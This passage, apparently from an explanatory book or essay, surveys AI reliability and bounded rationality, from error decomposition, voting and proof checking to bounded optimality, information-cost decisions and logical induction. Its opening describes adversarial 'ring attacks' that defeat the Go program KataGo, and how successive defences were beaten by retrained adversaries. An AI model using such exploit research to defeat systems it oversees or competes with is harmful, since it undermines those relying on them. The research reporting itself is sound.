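Perfect play in Go is far beyond any program, so KataGo was bound to have some weaknesses. The surprise was that it had one that amateurs could easily avoid, and that it proved so hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

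- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 92 per cent of games.
- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a program that beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. A new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games, though it did worse when the defender searched more.
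- Replacing the type of neural network also left the program open to ring attacks.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the strange positions that an adversary creates. Their results show that a Go program can be far better than the best people without being robust, though they do not prove that a robust Go program is impossible.

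### Easy questions

Language models also fail at things people find easy, without any opponent trying to trick them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, to test whether a model that answers one can also answer the others.

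The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 per cent. Compounding explains much of this drop, since four independent answers that each have a 97 per cent chance of being right have only an 89 per cent chance of all being right. In every group, these models found a correct answer at least once in four tries, so they mostly lacked consistency rather than ability.

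Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers on the test, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that has misread a picture may reason correctly from the wrong facts.

The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also define elementary tasks as those most people can do, a lower standard than requiring everyone to be right every time.

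### Consistent and erratic errors

A person can correct for a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high, but not for one that gives a different wrong reading each time. To find out which kind of error AI models make, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

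Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The study's main measure is the share of total error that comes from variance, which ranges from 0, when all the errors are consistent, to 1, when they are all erratic.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, the share of errors that were erratic rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had similar accuracy but more erratic errors, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the rise.

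The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so erratic errors made up a larger share of the error that remained.

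A model's erratic share can rise even when the model becomes more dependable. In the programming tasks, the model's code either passes or fails each automatic test. If the code passes a test in 80 per cent of runs, the error is 0.2, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so the erratic share is 80 per cent. If the model improves and its code passes in 90 per cent of runs, the error falls to 0.1 and the variance to 0.09, but the erratic share rises to 90 per cent.

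Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training goal matched the intended one. It therefore has little bearing on systems whose training rewards the wrong behaviour, which could fail consistently.

### Repetition and voting

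Voting works well against erratic errors. If three independent runs each get a step wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, at least two will get the same step wrong only about three times in a million. A majority vote at every step would raise the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly from 37 to 99.7 per cent.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. If each move were 99.9 per cent reliable, a run without voting would finish without an error less than once in 10⁴⁵⁵ attempts. The system generated at least three answers for every move, chose among them by vote, and completed the puzzle without an error. At the same reliability, if errors are independent and the winning answer needs a lead of three votes, a wrong move wins about once in a billion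 moves, so the whole puzzle has a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The method suits this puzzle because the puzzle, unlike most projects, divides into small steps, each with a known position and one correct move.

Voting cannot remove an error that most of the runs share. Suppose a tenth of the errors in the three-run example come from a misunderstanding that all the runs share. However many runs vote, one step in 10,000 still goes wrong, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps is only about 90 per cent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change.

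Shared errors appear to be common. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a model on the same task all succeeded or all failed 83 per cent of the time. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60 per cent. Using different models may help, but models that learned from similar data can make similar errors.

When redundant components vote on a result, the part that counts the votes can also fail. John von Neumann addressed this problem in lectures in 1952, when computers contained thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In his design, each signal travels on a bundle of wires, and its value is the state of most of them. Components repeatedly compare wires from the bundle and restore the majority value before errors accumulate, so the result never depends on a single vote counter. He estimated that, with components that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle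 of 1,000 wires would give a wrong signal about 3 per cent of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 wires about once in six billion. The method works only if components fail independently and less than about 1 per cent of the time.

### Checking answers

Checking each answer can work even when majority voting fails, because only one attempt has to be correct. If a system solves a problem in only 10 per cent of its attempts, the majority will be wrong. But with a perfect checker, 44 independent attempts give a 99 per cent chance of finding and recognizing a correct answer. This is especially useful for problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

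Machine-checked proof is the strongest example. A program such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so an AI can get nearly all its proofs wrong without the program accepting a false theorem. People must still trust the checker, which is much smaller than the AI, and make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

An imperfect checker becomes less useful as problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and one in every 1,000 wrong answers. If half of the proposed answers are correct, 99.9 per cent of those it accepts are correct. If only one in 10,000 is correct, about 91 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong.

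Many claims cannot be checked quickly. Anyone can confirm that a chess move is legal, but confirming that it is the best move may require searching an enormous number of positions. A 20-year forecast takes 20 years to check, and no formal proof can establish that a city has chosen the right goals for its transport plan. Actions may also be impossible to repeat or undo. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

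### Best and worst performance

The essay *On Jaggedness* observes that every AI model so far has made basic mistakes on some tasks. As a result, people who judge AI by its worst results see slow progress, while those who judge it by its best see fast progress. The two groups can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a system is superintelligent.

The definitions of superintelligence also differ in how they treat failures. KataGo was superhuman at Go by its ordinary results, but it was not efficient relative to people, because an amateur could see its mistake in the ring positions. A general system with a few such weaknesses could still exceed people on nearly all tasks. But if "exceed" means being at least as reliable in the worst case, one easily exploited weakness could keep the system from counting as better than people in a whole field.

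A fair comparison has to include people's worst performance too, since they get tired, misread instructions and fall for scams. It also has to consider what the work requires. A mathematician can throw away 99 bad proofs and keep one good one, so the best attempt matters most. But a bad decision at a power station has real consequences, so a system that makes better decisions than any person on most days could still be the wrong one to put in charge.

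## The best agent for a given machine

A computer with limited speed and memory will make some mistakes whatever program it runs. But it can run only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must do as well on average as any other. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed that AI researchers look for that program instead of trying to approximate perfect decisions.

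### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compared four standards of rationality, and a chess computer playing in a tournament can illustrate all of them.

A perfectly rational computer would always take the action with the highest expected score, given the information it has. Because time passes while it computes, it would have to find the best move instantly, which no real computer can do.

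Calculative rationality requires only that the computer eventually find the move that would have been best when it started thinking. A program that follows every line of play to the end of the game meets this standard, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose every game on time. Finding the best action can take too long outside games too. For decisions like the drug regulator's, Liu also proves that no polynomial-time program can choose the best action for every trial process and result, unless one action is best whatever the truth. The proof assumes that P differs from PP, a class of problems that includes deciding whether more than half of all switch settings satisfy a formula. Liu thinks the result justifies studying bounded rationality.

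Metalevel rationality takes into account the time that thinking takes. I. J. Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, called it "type II" rationality in 1971. The chess computer would examine exactly the lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find in the time available. But working out which lines to examine is itself a calculation, often a harder one than choosing the move. The computer should then work out how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end.

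Bounded optimality avoids this regress by fixing the program in advance. The best program for a machine M in a class of environments E is

l_opt = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

V(l, M, E) is the average utility that program l achieves when M runs it in environments from E. The program may contain a crude rule for when to stop thinking, such as "move after three minutes". It doesn't have to calculate during a game whether the rule is a good one, because the designer judges the whole program by its results. Any time spent deciding how long to think counts towards the program's running time, so V already accounts for it. AIXItl, by contrast, limits the programs it considers but not the far longer time it takes to consider them.

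Fixing the program in advance leaves the designer to find the best one. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Very few of them play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions, but nobody can test them all. The designer can spend years searching and use a much larger computer, but will usually be unable to prove that no better program exists.

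An agent's wasted effort is easier to measure. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) considers agents that gather as much information as possible before even a trivial task. It divides the effort an agent uses by the minimum the task needs, so an agent that uses five times the necessary effort scores five. It adds that being efficient does not always mean doing less, since the agent also has to be reliable. The method depends on knowing the minimum, so it works only for tasks that somebody already knows how to do with little effort.

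### Sorting mail

For simple machines, a designer can find the best program and prove that it is the best. Russell and Subramanian use the example of a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several procedures for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the answer from the most accurate procedure it has completed. A program in this example is a list of procedures to run in order.

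Suppose there are three procedures. The quick one takes 2 seconds and reads 20 per cent of postcodes correctly, the medium one takes 5 seconds and reads 50 per cent, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and reads 70 per cent. The machine scores 1 for a letter in the right bin and 0 otherwise.

| Program | Next letter always comes after 8 seconds | Next letter comes at a random time within 10 seconds | Random time, machine twice as fast |
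|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Quick, then medium, then slow | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.435 |

When the time is random, the medium procedure finishes before the next letter in half of cases and is right in half of those, so it scores 0.25. Running the quick procedure first also scores 0.25, because the quick answer helps when the next letter comes early but delays the better answer by two seconds. The best program is therefore not unique. It also depends on the machine and the environment. The slow procedure alone is best when the machine always has eight seconds, and the slow procedure beats the medium procedure on the faster machine.

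If the deadline is known, the best program is always a single procedure, the most accurate one that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second carries a fixed penalty, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest accuracy after subtracting its time penalty. A sequence of procedures can be better only if the deadline is uncertain.

Russell and Subramanian used a simulation to measure the advantage of running neural networks in sequence. The 40 networks took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. The one-second network was right 59 per cent of the time, the two-second network 83 per cent and the five-second network 99 per cent. When letters arrived at random, ten seconds apart on average, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Running a quick network first gave the machine an answer when the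 next letter came early, so it rejected fewer letters. The advantage grew when arrival times varied more.

Forty networks can form an enormous number of sequences. Russell and Subramanian proved that at least one of the best sequences runs from the least accurate network to the most accurate, which leaves 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. They also gave a method that builds the best sequence in a table, which takes on the order of a million steps here. If a machine has to learn its networks from practice letters, the resulting program is within 0.03 of the best as long as each network is within 0.01 of the best possible for its running time and each estimate of a network's accuracy is within 0.01 of the truth.

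The proof covers only programs that run complete procedures in a fixed order. A program that first briefly examined the handwriting and then chose a network to suit it might do better.

### Tolerating a constant factor

Exact bounded optimality is sensitive to small details of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if, for some constant k,

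V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every other program l′ and for every n above some fixed size. V* is the program's worst result in environments of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. A program that meets this standard needs only a faster machine to match any rival on hard enough problems.

This standard makes it possible to build one program for many deadlines. The program first runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on, until the actual deadline arrives. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline does on the original machine.

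For example, suppose the deadline turns out to be nine seconds. The procedure for a 16-second deadline is at least as good as the best one for nine seconds. It would finish after at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds on the original machine, and in less than eight seconds on the faster one.

If there is no deadline but an answer loses value the longer it takes, the designer has to give the program a level of quality to aim for. The program acts on the first answer that reaches that level. This is Simon's satisficing, except that the designer has calculated what counts as good enough.

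The looser standard allows a constant factor, *k*, which can be very large. If the fastest program for some problem is 1,000 bits long, Levin search meets the standard on that problem with a *k* of about 10³⁰¹. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program "unless *k* were enormous".

### A price on information

A theorist can also subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for the resources each decision uses, rather than compare programs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) identifies this and the search for the best member of a restricted class as the two main formal approaches to bounded rationality.

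Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, take the second approach. Their agent starts with a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each option before the agent has thought about the decision. It then chooses new probabilities p that maximize

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / p₀(x)).

U(x) is the utility of option x, so the first sum is the expected utility. The second sum is the divergence, a measure of how far the new policy is from the default. The number β represents the agent's resources, and a higher β makes it cheaper to depart from the default. The best policy is

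p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has two options, worth 1 and 0, its default is to choose between them by tossing a coin, and β is 1. The agent should choose the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent. This policy is worth 0.62 after subtracting the information cost. The coin toss is worth 0.5, and always choosing the better option is worth only 0.31, because its information cost is 0.69. If β is 5, the agent should choose the better option 99.3 per cent of the time, and this probability approaches 100 per cent as β grows without limit. The perfect maximizer is therefore the special case in which the information cost is zero. When β is 0, the agent follows its default.

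An agent can follow this policy without calculating the formula. It picks an option at random from its default and accepts it with probability e^(β(U − 1)), where 1 is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the option, it picks again. With β at 1, it always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one 37 per cent of the time, which produces the same 73 and 27 per cent. If one option in a million is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the average number of picks rises from one, when β is 0, towards a million as β grows, so perfect choice takes as many picks as a blind search of every option.

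The cost formula has a basis in physics. Squeezing a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box takes at least kT ln(1/p) of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For half the box, this is kT ln 2, Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Ortega and Braun also derive the logarithm by assuming that the cost of reaching a result depends only on its probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable results have higher costs.

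But divergence doesn't measure how much calculation a decision needs. Moving from an even default to certainty is a divergence of one bit whether the question is which of two numbers is larger or which of two chess moves wins. The theory can allow for this by using a different β for each task. Ortega and Braun similarly note that turning over a coin and turning round a train take different amounts of energy for one bit. Someone then has to measure β separately for each task, so the formula cannot predict which tasks will be hard.

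*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) measures how much information an agent lacks by "work-bounded complexity", the length of the shortest extra input that would let the agent reach a required level of performance within a fixed amount of work. Suppose an agent must factor a 2,000-bit number that is the product of two 1,000-bit primes. It needs no extra input if it has unlimited time, but it may need a hint if it has only a few seconds. A 1,000-bit hint is enough, because it can be one of the primes. The work includes reading the input and deciding which calculations to do.

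### Human thought as a use of limited resources

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people in an approach called resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths reviewed in 2020. A researcher describes a problem the mind has to solve, lists the mental procedures it could use and the time and effort each takes, and works out which procedure gives the best results once that time and effort are counted against it. The researcher then compares that procedure with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two do not match.

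Behavior that seems irrational can look sensible once we account for the machine's limits. When people estimate a quantity, they often start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. If each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, it makes sense to stop early.

In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues argued that people may often do best by acting on very few imagined possibilities, or hunches. Suppose the evidence makes one of two answers 70 per cent likely to be right, and each hunch favours that answer 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. Acting on one hunch earns 0.16 points on average, and following the majority of three earns 0.23. But if each hunch takes a second and carrying out the decision takes two more, one hunch earns 0.053 points a second and three earn 0.045. A calculation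 that always found the likelier answer would earn 0.40 points per decision, but it would earn more per second than one hunch only if it took less than five and a half seconds.

A researcher who waits until after seeing the behaviour to choose the list of procedures and estimate the resources each one uses could make almost anything look optimal. The approach is more convincing when the researcher measures those resources separately, or predicts how behaviour will change when time becomes more valuable. Even a person who made the best possible use of their brain could perform far worse than a faster machine with more memory.

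### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent with limited time can also be uncertain about things that follow from what it knows. Anyone who knows the definition of π has enough information to work out its 87,653rd digit, but few people could say whether that digit is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues call this logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016). Aaronson's 96 per cent confidence that P ≠ NP is another example, since no experiment could settle the question.

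Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, the rules of arithmetic imply it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner cannot meet this requirement for every statement. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that any computable set of beliefs about logic must be incomplete, because the consequences of the axioms eventually exceed any amount of storage.

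Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices. A slow process proves theorems one after another. If the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the process has proved the theorem, make 50 cents on every share without risking more than a fixed amount.

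The logical induction criterion requires that no trader that chooses its strategy in polynomial time can exploit the market in this way, making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The criterion also covers traders who combine statements that nobody can prove. If someone proves that at least one of two statements is true, a trader can buy ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, for a total of $5. Together the shares are worth at least $10, even if no one ever learns which statement is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would instead estimate whether each statement is provable.

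Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that meets the criterion. Each day it combines more of the possible traders into one large trader, giving less money to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. This requirement also deals with paradoxes such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". No price would be stable if traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, but when they switch gradually, their orders balance at a price very close to 50 cents.

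Any reasoner that meets the criterion assigns probabilities that become consistent in the limit. If the digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent at remote positions. It can also learn to recognize theorems before anyone proves them. Suppose a fast program produces one theorem a day, and the successive proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. The reasoner eventually gives each new theorem a probability close to 1 on the day it appears.

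The probabilities of theorems may take a very long time to approach 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate how long. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, the day after which the theorem's probability stays within that margin of 1. The probability of a statement that is not a theorem settles below 1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. A computer could then wait for either a proof or a missed deadline and so decide whether any statement is a theorem, which is impossible.

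Garrabrant and colleagues describe the program's running time as "abysmal". The program also cannot focus on a question that matters to someone, because it has no way to choose what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimates of how much computation a task needs. Logical induction is therefore closer to Solomonoff induction than to a practical method, although a computer can at least run it.

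*Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove something about its behaviour within a fixed budget. Without a proof, such a program treats a statement that is almost certainly true the same as one that is probably false. Logical induction would let it assign probabilities to these statements. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the logical induction criterion as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis. The criterion therefore resembles Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency relative to an observer, with fast traders as the observers, but a logical inductor may make exploitable mistakes for any length of time before it becomes efficient.

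### Decisions that depend on unfinished calculations

Good probabilities do not guarantee good decisions, because an agent may be part of what it is reasoning about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a choice between two boxes. The first always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first box and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew everything would know its own choice. But whichever box it chose, the other would be worth more, so no consistent agent can both know its choice and always take the better box.

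Their boundedly rational inductive agent learns from a long series of decisions. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- On average and in the long run, its own estimates of its rewards must not be too high.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to earn, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the hypothesis's total shortfall, the rewards it promised minus the rewards it delivered, grows without limit.

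In the example with two boxes, one hypothesis is that the agent should take the first box and will earn 0.5 by doing so. Taking that box always earns exactly 0.5, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times. The agent must therefore come to expect at least 0.5, which it can earn only by taking the first box almost every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Before each decision, each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose the agent can take a certain 0.4 or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.9 loses 0.4 on average whenever it wins the auction, so it runs out of money. If it promises 0.49 instead, it gains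 0.01 on average and can keep bidding. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record will get another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent loses less and less reward to these tests on average.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, although the extra factor can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Otherwise a hypothesis could copy the agent's calculation, recommend a different option from the one the agent chooses, and predict a higher reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never test the hypothesis.

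Oesterheld and colleagues compare their theory with bounded optimality. A designer can build one of their agents for almost any series of decisions, whereas a bounded-optimal program is generally hard to find. However, their agents may behave badly for any finite length of time, and they maximize only the reward from the current decision. The criterion also permits many different behaviours. For example, two of these agents that repeatedly play the same game can learn to cooperate, but they can also settle on many other outcomes. The theory guarantees only that each agent eventually averages at least as much reward as it could secure against the most hostile opponent.

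### What the best program depends on

Bounded optimality guarantees a best program for a given machine, although no computable agent is best on the Legg-Hutter scale. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must have the highest score. Blum's speed-up theorem does not prevent this, because its endless series of faster programs would eventually need more memory than the machine has. Unlike AIXI, the best program can run on the machine.

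The best program for a machine also depends on the environment and the goal. Russell and Subramanian's chess computer plays against a particular population of human grandmasters. The best program for that environment might set traps that people often fall into but another engine would see at once. A different program would be best against engines. Similarly, a computer that needs only a draw should play differently from one that needs a win.

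The best agent for a given machine may not have a fixed policy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) studies agents that are part of an environment much larger than themselves, where the best use of limited memory is to keep adapting. For instance, a delivery robot that can store the map of only one city has to overwrite it whenever it moves to another. Russell and Subramanian had already written that an agent too small for its environment would have to rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

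Being the best program for a machine also reveals little about how capable the machine is. A thermostat may already run the best program its circuit allows, but a data centre running a mediocre program can do far more.
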